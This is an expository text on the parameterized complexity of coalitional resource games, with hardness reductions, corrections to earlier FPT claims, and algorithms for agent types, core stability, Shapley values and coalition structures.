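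The problem is therefore NP-hard with one kind of resource, which makes it para-NP-hard in the number of kinds, as Shrot, Aumann and Kraus showed in 2009. Every goal requires one unit, so the hardness does not come from large numbers, unlike that of Partition. A table of reachable totals would not help, because the program also has to keep track of which agents it has satisfied.

Short lists of goals don't remove the hardness either. If each agent's list has two goals, the problem is Vertex Cover, with goals as vertices and agents as edges. But Vertex Cover is FPT in the cover size k, and the same branching works here when the coalition owns few units in total. The algorithm first achieves every goal that needs no resources. It then repeatedly picks an unsatisfied agent and tries each goal on that agent's list. Each choice uses at least one unit, so with k units and at most d goals per list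 there are at most dᵏ cases, or 59,049 for ten units and lists of three. The algorithm works for any number of kinds of resource, but it needs short lists, since Hitting Set with sets of unlimited size is W[1]-hard in k.

Hardness with one resource carries over easily to the related problems. To decide whether a coalition C succeeds, one can delete all the other agents and ask whether a successful coalition with exactly |C| members exists, which is how Chitnis and colleagues settled that case. One can also delete the other agents and ask whether the coalition of all but one member of C is maximal. The only larger coalition is C, so the answer is no exactly when C succeeds.

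### Few members, many goals

Shrot, Aumann and Kraus left open whether the successful coalition problem is FPT in the size of the coalition, and they expected small coalitions to help. Chitnis and colleagues proved two years later that the problem is W[1]-hard. Their reduction starts from Independent Set. The first step is to remove vertices that have no edges at all, since these can always join the independent set, and to lower k accordingly. The rest of the construction is as follows:

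1. Create k agents, each of which will choose one vertex.
2. Give each agent its own list of n goals, one for each vertex, so that no two agents share a goal.
3. Create one kind of resource for each edge, and give every agent one unit of each kind. The coalition then owns k units of each.
4. Let a goal require k units of an edge's resource if its vertex is an end of that edge, and none otherwise.

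A single goal uses up the whole supply of the resource for every edge at its vertex. Two agents can't choose adjacent vertices, because they would need 2k units of the joining edge's resource and have only k. They can't choose the same vertex either, because it has at least one edge and they would need 2k units of that edge's resource. The agents therefore succeed exactly when they can choose k different vertices with no edges between them. Achieving extra goals never helps, since it only increases the resources needed.

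Take a triangle with vertices 1, 2 and 3, and a fourth vertex joined only to vertex 3. For k = 2 there are two agents, eight goals and four kinds of resource. The agents own two units of each kind, and their goals have these requirements:

| Vertex chosen | Edge 1–2 | Edge 1–3 | Edge 2–3 | Edge 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

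If one agent chooses vertex 1 and the other vertex 4, they need (2, 2, 0, 2) and succeed. If they choose vertices 1 and 2, they need (4, 2, 2, 0), which is too much of the resource for the edge between those vertices. If both choose vertex 4, they need four units of the last resource, which is also too many. For k = 3 there are three agents with three units of each kind, and all 64 ways of choosing fail because the graph has no independent set of three vertices.

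The number of agents in the game equals k, so the reduction preserves the parameter. It also shows why a small coalition helps less than one might expect. Each member needs only one goal, but the chosen goals must fit together within the coalition's resources, which is a packing problem. Having few members limits how many goals are chosen, but there can still be hundreds to choose from.

### Coalitions of two or three

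Since one goal per member is enough, a program can solve the problem by trying every choice of one goal from each member's list. Chitnis and colleagues give the running time as |G|^|C| times the number of kinds of resource, so the problem is in XP.

With 200 goals and 20 kinds of resource, a coalition of three has at most eight million choices to check. Each takes about 60 steps, so the search finishes in half a second at a billion steps a second. A coalition of five takes about nine hours, and a coalition of ten about 650 million years. W[1]-hardness is therefore no obstacle for a joint venture between two or three firms. Trying every set of goals, which works for ten goals, would involve 2²⁰⁰ sets here.

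Those figures assume that every member would accept any of the 200 goals. If each member's list has only five goals, a coalition of ten has 5¹⁰ choices, or just under ten million, and the search takes about two seconds. The problem is therefore FPT when the parameter combines the size of the coalition with the length of the longest list. In applications with small coalitions, it is worth checking how long the lists are before giving up on an exact answer.

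FPT ≠ W[1] excludes only an exponent that stays constant as the coalition grows, so a better algorithm might still reduce the exponent from |C| to, say, its square root. Researchers used to rule out this improvement with the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which implied that no algorithm finds cliques of size k in time F(k) · nᵒ⁽ᵏ⁾. Now that ETH has been refuted, Molter points to a replacement from Szeider, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. It states that, given a graph whose vertices form k rows of k, no algorithm can decide in time 2 to the power o(k log k) whether some clique includes one vertex from each row. There are kᵏ ways to pick one vertex per row. If the hypothesis is true, the old bound for Clique still holds, and by the reduction above no algorithm can solve the successful coalition problem in time F(|C|) times |G| to the power o(|C|).

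The grid problem is close to a coalition problem. Each row becomes an agent, and each vertex in the row becomes a goal on that agent's list. For every two vertices in different rows with no edge between them, the coalition owns one unit of a separate resource, and each of the two goals needs one unit of it. The agents succeed exactly when the clique exists. Even when k agents have only k goals each, the hypothesis therefore implies that no algorithm improves on trying all kᵏ choices by more than a constant factor in the exponent. According to Brunner and colleagues, a recent, faster algorithm for finding cliques improves only that constant on grid instances. The weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis doesn't exclude an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ steps. For ten agents, that would mean about a thousand steps, compared with ten billion choices.

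### Exactly k members

If the organiser also has to choose the members, the program can try every group of k agents with every choice of goals. With a thousand agents, 20 kinds of resource and five goals on each list, this takes half a second for k = 2 and about twenty minutes for k = 3. As before, this is an XP algorithm, and there is probably no FPT one. The earlier single-goal construction turns independent sets of size k into successful coalitions of size k, so the problem is W[1]-hard in k even with only one goal.

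A reduction from Clique gives the same result and will also be useful for maximal coalitions. Each vertex v becomes an agent with one goal that no other agent shares. Each vertex also gets its own kind of resource. The agents for v's neighbours each own one unit of v's resource, and no other agent owns any. Agent v's goal requires k − 1 units of v's resource and nothing else.

A coalition can then satisfy v only if it includes at least k − 1 of v's neighbours. A coalition of exactly k agents has only k − 1 members besides v, so all of them must be neighbours of v. The same applies to every member, so the coalition succeeds exactly when its vertices form a clique.

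The words "exactly k" are essential. A ring of four vertices with k = 3 contains no triangle, so no coalition of three succeeds. But the coalition of all four agents succeeds, because each has two neighbours in it and needs only two units.

### Maximal coalitions

A coalition C is maximal if every larger coalition containing it fails. Shrot, Aumann and Kraus's proof that deciding maximality is hard when C is small has a gap, because their reduction enforces at least k members where it needs exactly k. Their conclusion is still correct, because one can leave out a member of the small coalition in the Independent Set construction, as with a single resource.

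Repairing the original approach gives a stronger result. The repair is derived here and does not come from either paper. It starts with the game built from Clique and adds an agent, z, whose only goal requires no resources, and a new kind of resource. Agent z owns k units of the new resource and nobody else owns any. The goal of each agent except z now also requires one unit of it. The problem is to decide whether the coalition {z} is maximal.

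Suppose a larger coalition succeeds, and let S be its members other than z. Each member of S has its own goal, so the coalition must achieve |S| goals that use the new resource. There are only k units of this resource, so S has at most k members. Since z owns none of the old resources, each member of S also needs k − 1 neighbours within S, so S has at least k members. Therefore S has exactly k members, and they form a clique.

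Conversely, if the graph has a clique of size k, its agents can join z. Each of them has k − 1 neighbours in the coalition, and their goals use exactly the k units that z owns. So {z} is maximal if and only if the graph has no clique of size k. In the ring with k = 3, all four agents would now need four units of the new resource, but z has only three. Any three of them still fail because some have too few neighbours in the coalition, so {z} is maximal.

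Clique is NP-hard when k is part of the input, so the maximal coalition problem is co-NP-hard even for a coalition of one. Unless P = NP, this rules out both XP and FPT algorithms. The same holds for deciding whether a coalition is both maximal and successful, because z can achieve its free goal alone. Maximality is hard to decide even for a small coalition because the coalitions that might replace it can be large.

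An organiser may only want to know whether any single outsider could join. This is much easier to answer for a small coalition, because the program can add each outsider in turn and check whether the enlarged coalition succeeds. For a pair of agents among a thousand, with 200 goals and 20 kinds of resource as before, this takes 998 searches of half a second each, or about eight minutes. A size limit helps less when all the agents in a network must be divided into teams, because that problem is NP-hard even when no team may have more than three members.

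### Questions about the use of resources

When the limits b(r) equal what the coalition owns, the resource-bounds problem is the successful coalition problem, so it is W[1]-hard when parameterised by coalition size and NP-hard with a single kind of resource. Chitnis and colleagues list it as co-W[1]-hard and co-para-NP-hard, based on the faulty reduction described earlier. It could be co-para-NP-hard only if NP = co-NP, because a suitable set of goals can be checked in polynomial time.

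The problem also translates back into the successful coalition problem if we replace the amount of each resource r that the coalition owns with the smaller of that amount and b(r). For example, a coalition that owns ten lorries but may use only six is in the same position as one that owns six. The algorithm that tries one goal per member therefore applies unchanged.

The same algorithm decides whether a resource is necessary or strictly necessary, and whether a given set of goals is Pareto-efficient or uses as little of a resource as possible. In each case the program searches for a successful set that uses little, and dropping a surplus goal never increases the use of any resource. These problems are still hard for larger coalitions or with few kinds of resource, because the reductions of Chitnis and colleagues keep the coalition the same and add only one resource.

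Conflicting coalitions are an exception, because the definition covers every successful set, including wasteful ones. Another reduction from Independent Set shows that the problem is co-NP-hard even for two coalitions of one agent each. Agent a wants any one of n goals, one for each vertex of a graph without isolated vertices. Each goal requires one unit of fuel and one unit of a separate resource for every edge at its vertex. Agent a owns n units of fuel and one unit of each edge's resource, so it can achieve several goals at once exactly when their vertices form an independent set. Agent b owns exactly what its single goal requires, which is k − 1 units of fuel and a permit.

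Now let the fuel limit be k − 1 units and every other limit be one. Agent b's goal is within the limits but leaves no fuel for a, so any successful set for a clashes with it. The two coalitions therefore conflict in the required sense unless a has a successful set that exceeds the fuel limit by itself. Such a set corresponds to an independent set of at least k vertices. One goal would be enough to satisfy agent a, but the program has to compute how many a could achieve.

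## Few agents and few kinds of resource together

The successful coalition problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by coalition size, and NP-hard even with one kind of resource. The first hardness proof uses a separate resource for every edge of a graph, and the second uses many agents. Neither proof covers cases where both numbers are small, such as a joint venture of five firms that pool money, staff and machine time.

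The problem is not FPT when the parameter is the number of agents plus the number of kinds of resource, unless FPT = W[1]. Shrot, Aumann and Kraus claimed in 2009 that it is FPT, and Chitnis and colleagues extended the claim two years later to six more problems about coalitional resource games (CRGs). Both papers rely on a theorem about integer linear programs (ILPs) that does not cover their program.

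### The integer program

For a given coalition C, the program has one unknown x_g for each goal g, which is 1 if the coalition achieves the goal and 0 otherwise. It has these constraints:

- For each member i, the sum of x_g over the goals on i's list is at least 1.
- For each resource r, the sum of req(g, r) · x_g over all goals is at most en(C, r).
- Each x_g is 0 or 1.

If the coalition is not given, each agent i gets an unknown yᵢ, which is 1 if the agent takes part. This yᵢ replaces the 1 in the agent's constraint, and the sum of yᵢ · en(i, r) replaces en(C, r). Requiring the yᵢ to add up to k restricts the search to coalitions of exactly k members. A resource is necessary if no solution remains when x_g is set to 0 for every goal g that uses it.

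All this describes the problems correctly, but the running time is wrong. Chitnis and colleagues count one constraint per agent and one per resource, and cite a textbook by Flum and Grohe for the theorem that ILP feasibility is FPT in the number of constraints. They do not count the two bounds per goal that keep each x_g between 0 and 1.

The theorem is true if every inequality is counted. Suppose there are m inequalities and the unknowns may be any integers, including negative ones. Only the values of the m left-hand sides matter, and these values form a regular grid in m dimensions. At most m basis vectors generate the grid, so an equivalent program needs at most m unknowns, and the algorithm from Lenstra's *Integer Programming with a Fixed Number of Variables* (1983) applies to it.

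For a given coalition, the upper bounds are unnecessary, because achieving a goal twice satisfies nobody new and uses more resources, but the lower bounds are essential. Suppose a coalition owns one lorry, its members all want a goal that requires five, and another goal that nobody wants requires four. Setting the unwanted goal's unknown to −1 "returns" four lorries, and the program wrongly reports that the coalition succeeds. Ruling out negative values takes one inequality per goal, and the number of goals is not part of the parameter.

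### What few constraints can still express

When the unknowns must be non-negative, a single equation is enough for NP-hardness. *Tight complexity lower bounds for integer linear programming with few constraints* (Knop, Pilipczuk and Wrochna, 2018) gives the example of Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the given numbers add up to a target t. Each number sⱼ has an unknown xⱼ that is 0 or 1, and the only equation sets the sum of sⱼxⱼ equal to t.

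This shows that the proof fails, but the claim about coalitions could still be true. For a coalition of fixed size, trying every combination of one goal per member takes polynomial time, so the successful coalition problem cannot be NP-hard for a fixed number of agents unless P = NP. Refuting the claim therefore requires showing W[1]-hardness instead.

*On the Optimality of Pseudo-polynomial Algorithms for Integer Programming* (Fomin, Panolan and colleagues, 2016) encodes the search for a small pattern in a large graph as an integer linear program (ILP) with few equations. To make two choices agree on a vertex, one adds the vertex's number a to an equation, the other adds n − a, and the equation requires a total of n. The paper states its lower bound under the exponential time hypothesis, but the reduction doesn't depend on it. If the pattern is a clique, the reduction proves that ILP feasibility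 is W[1]-hard in the number of equations, even with small coefficients.

A CRG cannot express an equation directly, since a resource only sets an upper limit on what the goals use. Two resources with complementary amounts can express one together.

### A clique hidden in the amounts

The refutation below is derived here and does not come from either CRG paper. It starts from Multicoloured Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices are coloured with k colours has a clique containing one vertex of each colour. This problem is W[1]-hard because Clique reduces to it. The reduction makes k copies of every vertex, one in each colour, and joins two copies of different colours if their originals are adjacent.

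The construction has five steps:

1. Number the vertices of each colour from 1 to at most n.
2. Create an agent for each colour, with one goal for each vertex of that colour.
3. Create an agent for each pair of colours, with one goal for each edge between the two.
4. For each pair of colours, and for each of the two colours in it, create two kinds of resource, called "up" and "down". Let the coalition of all the agents own n units of each.
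5. Let the goal for vertex number v require v units of up and n − v units of down, for every pair that includes its colour. Let the goal for an edge whose end in that colour is number u require n − u units of up and u units of down.

If the agents choose vertex v and an edge with end u, they need v + n − u units of up. They have only n, so v can be at most u. They also need n − v + u units of down, so u can be at most v. The two numbers must therefore be equal. With n = 5 and vertex number 2, for example, the needs are as follows:

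| Edge's end in that colour | Up needed (5 owned) | Down needed (5 owned) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| 4 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 4 = 7 |

All the agents can succeed together exactly when they can choose one vertex of each colour and, for every pair of colours, an edge that joins the two chosen vertices, so that the chosen vertices form a clique. Achieving extra goals does not help, because the lists do not overlap and every extra goal uses more resources.

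The game has k + k(k − 1)/2 agents and 2k(k − 1) kinds of resource, or 15 agents and 40 kinds when k = 5. Both numbers depend only on k, so the successful coalition problem is W[1]-hard when the parameter is the number of agents plus the number of kinds of resource. No goal requires more than n units of any resource, so the hardness does not come from large numbers.

The other claims fail too, because the reductions from the successful coalition problem to the rest, used earlier for coalition size, add no agents and at most one kind of resource. The problems about success and resource use, apart from conflicting coalitions, remain in XP because a program can go through all 2ⁿ coalitions of n agents and, for each, try every choice of one goal per member.

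No correction seems to have been published. Chitnis, Chan and Sarpatwar reproduce the 2009 claim in a table of results in *Scribe Notes for "Parameterized Complexity of Problems in Coalition Resource Games"*. The table also lists the search for exactly k members as FPT in the number of goals, but the single-goal reduction from Independent Set refutes this.

### The open case of conflicting coalitions

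Chitnis and colleagues left one problem open for this parameter, conflicting coalitions. A goal that both coalitions choose counts only once towards the joint use of resources, which introduces products of unknowns into their program. They knew of no fixed-parameter result for such quadratic programs. The program also looks for just one pair of successful sets that conflicts, whereas the definition requires every pair to conflict.

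Conflicting coalitions is co-W[1]-hard in agents plus resources, meaning that its complement is W[1]-hard. This follows from the hardness of the successful coalition problem. The reduction maps a coalition C to the question of whether C conflicts with itself when the limits equal what C owns. If C has a successful set, pairing this set with itself stays within the limits, so the answer is no. If C has none, there are no pairs to check, so the answer is yes.

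If the amounts may be large, the problem is co-NP-hard even with two agents and one kind of resource, by a reduction from Subset Sum that is also derived here. The reduction first doubles all the numbers and the target, which makes them even without changing the answer. The doubled target is T. Agent a owns T units of fuel and has one goal for each number, which requires that many units. Agent b owns T − 1 units and has a single goal that requires all of them. The limit on fuel is also T − 1.

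Every doubled number is at least 2, so agent a does not have enough resources to achieve b's goal as well as one of its own. Its successful sets are therefore the non-empty groups of numbers that add up to at most T. A group that adds up to exactly T exceeds the limit by itself, so the coalitions do not conflict in the required sense. Any other successful group stays within the limit alone but exceeds it when combined with b's goal. The answer is therefore yes exactly when no group adds up to exactly T. This rules out even an XP algorithm unless P = NP.

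### When the amounts are small

The 2009 claim still holds if the parameter includes a third quantity, the largest requirement N. Each goal has a profile that records which members of C want it and how much of each resource it requires. If two goals have the same profile, achieving both never helps, so the program can delete one of them. At most 2ᶜ · (N + 1)ʳ goals remain, where c is the number of members and r the number of kinds of resource. Since one goal per member is enough, the program can then try every set of at most c goals. The number of sets depends only on the parameter, so the problem is FPT, however much of each resource the members own.

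With five members, three kinds of resource and requirements of at most 4 units, there are up to 31 × 125 = 3,875 useful profiles. Trying all sets of up to five profiles would take nearly three months at a billion sets a second. A much faster method uses a table with an entry for every subset of the members and every combination of amounts used. Each entry records whether the goals considered so far can satisfy that subset with those amounts. Five goals use at most 20 units of each resource, so the table has 32 × 21³ entries, or about 300,000. Updating it for all 3,875 goals takes roughly 1.1 billion steps, or about a second.

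The theory of ILPs also gives this result. Papadimitriou showed in 1981 that programs with a fixed number of equations are solvable in polynomial time if the numbers in them are small. Eisenbrand and Weismantel (2017), in *Proximity results and faster algorithms for Integer Programming using the Steinitz Lemma*, found a much faster method. If there are m equations with coefficients of at most Δ, a solution is a collection of steps in m dimensions that lead from zero to b, the vector on the right-hand side of the equations. In a CRG, each step achieves one goal or uses up one spare unit. A lemma that Steinitz proved in 1913 implies that the steps can always be ordered so that the path stays within 2mΔ of the straight line to b in every coordinate. The algorithm therefore has to search only the whole-number points near that line, of which there are at most (4mΔ + 1)ᵐ times the sum of the entries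 of b.

The search near the line allows a step to repeat any number of times. This is harmless in the successful coalition problem, but with conflicting coalitions it could make an agent appear to exceed a limit by counting one goal twice. Eisenbrand and Weismantel's method can also handle upper bounds on the unknowns, but its running time then includes a factor of Δ to the power m(m + 1). *Subset Sum and Integer Programming Feasibility Test in Near-Optimal Time* (Chen, Mao and Zhang, 2026) reduces this exponent to m + ε for any fixed ε > 0. With eight constraints and coefficients up to 10, the factor falls from 10⁷² to little more than 10⁸, although both running times also include a factor that depends on m.

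With such an algorithm, conflicting coalitions becomes FPT in the number of agents, the number of resources and the largest requirement together. The answer is no if either coalition has a successful set that exceeds some limit, or if the two have successful sets that jointly fit within the limits. A separate program with 0/1 unknowns can check each coalition against each limit. In the joint case, each goal has three unknowns, for "only the first coalition achieves it", "only the second does" and "both do". The joint use of resources is then a sum with no products of unknowns. The program doesn't need to prevent two of a goal's unknowns from both being 1, since that only increases the resources used.

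### One resource in large amounts

Finding the least amount of one resource that a coalition needs to succeed turns the ILP into an optimisation problem. *Bounded Integer Programming in Almost N²ᵈ Time* (2026), by the same three authors, gives an algorithm for this with an exponent of 2m + ε. *Even Faster Algorithms for Bounded Integer Programming* (2026) lowers the exponent to about 1.96m, a result that GPT-6.2 Astra obtained from two earlier papers with almost no human input. Both running times grow only polynomially with the number of digits in the coefficients of the objective, so the amounts of one resource may be very large as long as the amounts of the others are small.

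With a single kind of resource, the problem is FPT in the size of the coalition alone, and the algorithm doesn't need an ILP. For each subset S of the members, let T(S) be the smallest amount of the resource needed to achieve a set of goals that satisfies everyone in S. T of the empty set is 0. For any other S, the algorithm considers each goal g that somebody in S wants and computes req(g) + T(R), where R is the set of members of S who do not want g. T(S) is the smallest of these totals. The coalition C succeeds if T(C) is at most the amount of the resource it owns.

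Suppose a and b both want a goal that costs 3, b and c both want another that costs 3, and a and c each have a goal of their own that costs 2. Then T is 2 for {a} and for {c}, and 3 for {b, c}. For all three members, choosing a's own goal and adding T({b, c}) gives a total of 5, and no other first choice gives a lower total. With 20 members and 200 goals, the calculation takes about 210 million steps, or a fifth of a second. Trying every combination of one goal per member would mean checking up to 200²⁰ combinations.

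The same idea can remove one dimension from the earlier table. Each entry can record the smallest amount of one chosen resource instead of whether a combination of amounts is possible. With ten members, 200 goals and two kinds of resource, the program makes about 205 million updates if requirements for one resource are at most 100 units, whatever the amounts of the other.

The problem is already hard with two resources if their amounts can be large. The k(k − 1) comparisons in the clique construction, one for each colour in each pair, can be written as the digits of a number in base 2n. The goal for vertex number v has the digit v in every position for its colour. The goal for an edge has the digit n − u in the position for each of its two ends, where u is that end's vertex number. All other digits are 0. Only two chosen goals contribute to any position, and those two digits add up to at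 most 2n − 1, so nothing carries over. The choices therefore match exactly when every digit of the sum is n. With n = 5, for example, the base is ten and the sum must be 55…5.

Each goal requires as many units of the first resource as its number, and the coalition owns exactly the target number of units, so the total can't exceed the target. For the second resource, each goal requires M minus its number, where M is at least as large as any of the numbers. The coalition owns M times the number of agents, minus the target, so the total can't fall below the target. The problem is therefore W[1]-hard when parameterised by coalition size, with two kinds of resource.

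The following table gives the complexity of the successful coalition problem when coalition size is a parameter. "Small" means that no requirement exceeds a fixed power of the number of goals.

| Kinds of resource | Small requirements | Requirements of any size |
|---|---|---|
| One | FPT | FPT |
| A fixed number, two or more | FPT | W[1]-hard |
| Any number, as a second parameter | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |

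An organiser whose amounts are too large for the table method can measure them in coarser units, such as tonnes instead of kilograms. If the organiser rounds every requirement up and the coalition's total supply down, any set of goals that the program finds is also achievable with the original amounts. If the program finds none, the coalition may still succeed, but its spare supply would be smaller than the amount lost to rounding.

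## Many agents of few types

A relief operation with a thousand volunteers has too many agents for an algorithm that is practical only when there are few, but the volunteers may differ in only a few ways. Some drive, some cook and some are medics, and one driver may be as useful as another. Shrot, Aumann and Kraus (2010), in *On Agent Types in Coalition Formation Problems*, observed that hardness proofs for coalition problems usually need every agent to be different. The reductions above that choose members from a large graph turn each vertex into an agent with its own goals or endowment, so they do not work if most of the agents are interchangeable.

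### Strategic and representational types

Let v(C) be the value of a coalition C. Two agents i and j have the same strategic type if v(C ∪ {i}) = v(C ∪ {j}) for every coalition C that contains neither of them. They have the same representational type if the description of the game gives them the same data, such as the same goals and endowment. Agents with the same representational type always have the same strategic type, but agents whose data differ may also share a strategic type.

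Shrot and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weighted voting game, in which a coalition wins if its members' total weight is at least a threshold, or quota. Three agents have weights 30, 40 and 50, and the threshold is 60. There are three representational types, since all the weights differ. But any two agents win and no agent wins alone, so there is only one strategic type. If the threshold were 80, the agents with weights 30 and 40 would still be equivalent, because each could win only with the help of the agent with weight 50. That agent would then have a separate strategic type.

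A coalition's value depends only on how many agents of each type it has. Suppose two coalitions C and D have the same number of agents of each type. If they differ, some agent i is in C but not D, and some agent j of the same type is in D but not C. By the definition of a type, replacing i with j doesn't change the value of C, and it gives C one more member in common with D. Repeating this turns C into D, so the two coalitions have the same value.

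A coalition can be written as a profile, a list of how many members it has of each type. With n agents and t types, there are at most (n/t + 1)ᵗ profiles. A hundred agents split into types of 33, 33 and 34 have 34 × 34 × 35 = 40,460 profiles, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions, or about 10³⁰.

### Payments that keep everyone together

Suppose all n agents work together and share what they earn. The core is the set of ways to divide the total so that every coalition gets at least what it could earn on its own. A direct test of whether such a division exists has one constraint for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions.

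If the core contains any payments, it contains some that treat all agents of a type equally. Swapping the payments of two agents of the same type gives payments that are also in the core. Because the constraints are linear, averaging over all such rearrangements does too. The test therefore needs only t unknowns, one payment for each type, and one constraint for each profile. This linear program allows fractional payments, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of profiles.

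For weighted graph games, Shrot and colleagues reduce the number of constraints to about 2ᵗ. In these games the agents are vertices of a graph whose edge weights may be negative, and a coalition's value is the total weight of the edges between its members. Deciding whether the core is empty is NP-hard in general. But suppose the weight between agents of the same type is never negative. Each extra agent of a type then adds at least as much to a coalition as the one before, because it has edges to more agents of its own type. If adding one of them is worth its payment, adding all of them is at least as good. Only coalitions that take all or none of each type therefore need constraints, so the problem is FPT in the number of types.

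The condition on weights within a type matters. For example, a game might have ten workers and two managers, with a weight of 5 between each worker and each manager, −1 between any two workers and −40 between the managers. Together, the twelve are worth 100 − 45 − 40 = 15. Paying each worker 0.5 and each manager 5 distributes the full amount, and neither the ten workers nor the two managers would gain by leaving together. But five workers and one manager are worth 25 − 10 = 15 by themselves and receive only 7.5. The other five workers and the other manager are also worth 15, so the two groups need 30 in total, but only 15 is available, and the core is empty.

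Even with negative weights within a type, a fast algorithm exists if all the weights are small. Deng and Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that the core of a graph game is empty exactly when the agents can be split into two sides with a negative total weight between them. In the example, the total between the two halves is −15. Finding such a split is an integer program with a quadratic objective and two unknowns per type, the number of its agents on each side. Daniel Lokshtanov's 2015 algorithm solves these programs in FPT time if the parameter includes both the number of unknowns and the largest weight.

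### Power and fair shares

The Shapley value divides the total fairly by paying each agent the average amount it adds to the value when the agents join one by one in a random order. There are n! orders, but with few types the program only needs to consider the profile of the agents who joined earlier. It averages the agent's contribution over these profiles, weighting each by the probability that exactly those numbers of each type came first.

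For example, a legislature has one party with three seats and four parties with one seat each, and a law needs four votes to pass. If the parties join a coalition in random order, the number of small parties that join before the large one is equally likely to be anything from zero to four. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one when that number is one, two or three, so its Shapley value is 3/5, and each small party's is 1/10. This calculation considers five profiles instead of 120 orders.

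*Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2008) uses the same kind of counting for the Banzhaf index, which measures how many coalitions an agent can turn from losing to winning. In this example, the large party can do so for 14 of the 16 possible coalitions of small parties. For n agents with k different weights, the algorithm takes on the order of k(n/k)ᵏ steps, or about 111,000 for a hundred agents and three weights.

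Both methods are XP algorithms, since the number of types appears in the exponent. A hundred agents split equally into ten types have about 26 billion profiles, which take half a minute to list at a billion a second. Split equally into twenty types, they have about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, which take six weeks. Some games have shortcuts; in a weighted graph game, for instance, an agent's Shapley value is half the total weight of its edges, however many types there are.

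### Agents who share a list of goals

In a coalitional resource game (CRG), a given coalition whose members have t different lists of goals needs at most t goals to succeed, one from each list. A program can try every choice of goals in about |G|ᵗ rounds. The members' endowments do not affect the number of choices, because only their sum matters once the coalition is known. After the program has added up the endowments, checking a coalition of a thousand agents with three different lists is therefore about as easy as checking a coalition of three.

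The exponent probably cannot be made constant. Chitnis and colleagues proved that the successful coalition problem is W[1]-hard when parameterised by coalition size. A coalition of k agents has at most k types, so their reduction also proves W[1]-hardness in the number of types.

Adding the number of kinds of resource to the parameter does not make the problem fixed-parameter tractable (FPT), because the reduction that encodes a clique in the resource amounts uses few agents as well as few kinds of resource. A claim that the problem is FPT for types and resources together is therefore wrong if it relies on counting only the constraints for types and resources in an integer linear program (ILP), as the 2009 proof for few agents did. The result for graph games does not have this gap, because payments may be fractional and so its program is not an ILP.

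Having few types helps more with problems that are hard even for tiny coalitions, such as testing whether C is maximal. Let t now be the number of different lists among all the agents. The earlier method checks one group of satisfied agents for each set of goals, but it now needs only the sets of at most t goals, which takes about |G|ᵗ rounds. Without a bound on t, the problem is co-NP-hard even for a coalition of one.

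Finding a coalition of exactly k members is NP-hard even with a single goal, but it also becomes tractable when there are few goals and few types. Here, two agents have the same type if they have the same list of goals and the same endowment. For each set of goals, an integer linear program (ILP) finds how many agents to take from each satisfied type so that the coalition has k members and enough resources. The ILP has at most t unknowns, where t is the number of types, so Lenstra's algorithm solves it in FPT time. By this argument, the problem is FPT in the number of goals plus the number of types. For example, ten goals and five types give 1,023 programs with at most five unknowns each.

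### The best division, one profile at a time

Aziz and de Keijzer (2011), in *Complexity of coalition structure generation*, applied types to the planner's problem of finding the coalition structure with the highest total value. Let f(a₁, …, aₜ) be the best total for a group with aᵢ agents of each type i. The empty group has f = 0. For any other group, the algorithm considers every profile (b₁, …, bₜ) that the group could spare for one coalition, with at least one agent in it, and takes the largest value of

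v(b₁, …, bₜ) + f(a₁ − b₁, …, aₜ − bₜ).

The algorithm fills in a table from the smallest groups upwards, so the second term has always been computed by the time it is needed. A second table records the coalition chosen for each entry, so the planner can recover the division itself.

This example has three firefighters and two medics. In each cell below, the first number is the value of a single coalition with that profile, and the second is the highest total value the same agents can achieve if they can split up.

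| | No medics | One medic | Two medics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No firefighters | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| One firefighter | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Two firefighters | 3 / 3 | 6 / 6 | 7 / 8 |
| Three firefighters | 4 / 4 | 7 / 7 | 8 / 10 |

Two firefighters and two medics are worth 7 in one coalition but 8 as two mixed pairs. If a third firefighter joins them, one mixed pair is worth 4 and the remaining two firefighters and one medic can earn at most 6. The total is 10, compared with 8 for a single coalition of all five. The table has 12 entries, while five agents can form 52 coalition structures.

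Filling the table takes at most about n²ᵗ steps, plus the time to compute up to nᵗ values. For the hundred agents in three types, the algorithm makes about 220 million comparisons in about a fifth of a second, although the agents can form more than 10¹¹⁵ structures. With five equal types it takes about eleven minutes, and with ten it takes about fifty years.

In the conference version of their paper, Aziz and de Keijzer state the result only for monotonic games, in which adding an agent never lowers a coalition's value. The proof does not depend on this condition, and they omit it in the other version, so the algorithm also works for non-monotonic games.

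No algorithm that can only query the values of coalitions solves the general problem in FPT time. Suppose one profile is worth 1 and every other profile is worth 0. In the worst case, the algorithm has to query every profile to determine whether the valuable one exists, and the number of profiles grows like nᵗ for fixed t. A faster algorithm has to use a formula or rule that determines the values.

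### Results for particular games

Aziz and de Keijzer also worked out how hard it is to find the best structure in many well-known games. The table below gives their main results and an earlier result they cite for skill games with any number of skills.

| Game | Source of a coalition's value | Finding the best structure |
|---|---|---|
| Any game, fixed number of known types | Any rule that a computer can apply in polynomial time | Polynomial |
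| Weighted voting, fixed number of weights | 1 if the weights reach the quota, otherwise 0 | Polynomial |
| Weighted voting, any weights | The same | NP-hard, even to guarantee more than half the best total |
| Skill game, fixed number of skills | Tasks for which the members have the skills | Polynomial |
| Skill game, any number of skills | The same | NP-hard, even with one task |
| Graph game, no negative weights | Edges between members | Polynomial: one coalition of all agents |
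| Graph game, any weights | The same | NP-hard |
| Matching or network flow | Best matching between members, or largest flow through their links | Polynomial: one coalition of all agents |
| Spanning connectivity | 1 if the members' links connect the whole network | Polynomial: disjoint spanning trees |
| Independent set | Largest set of members with no edges between them | Polynomial: every agent alone |
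| Simple game given by its minimal winning coalitions | 1 if the coalition contains one on the list | NP-hard, even to approximate within any constant factor |

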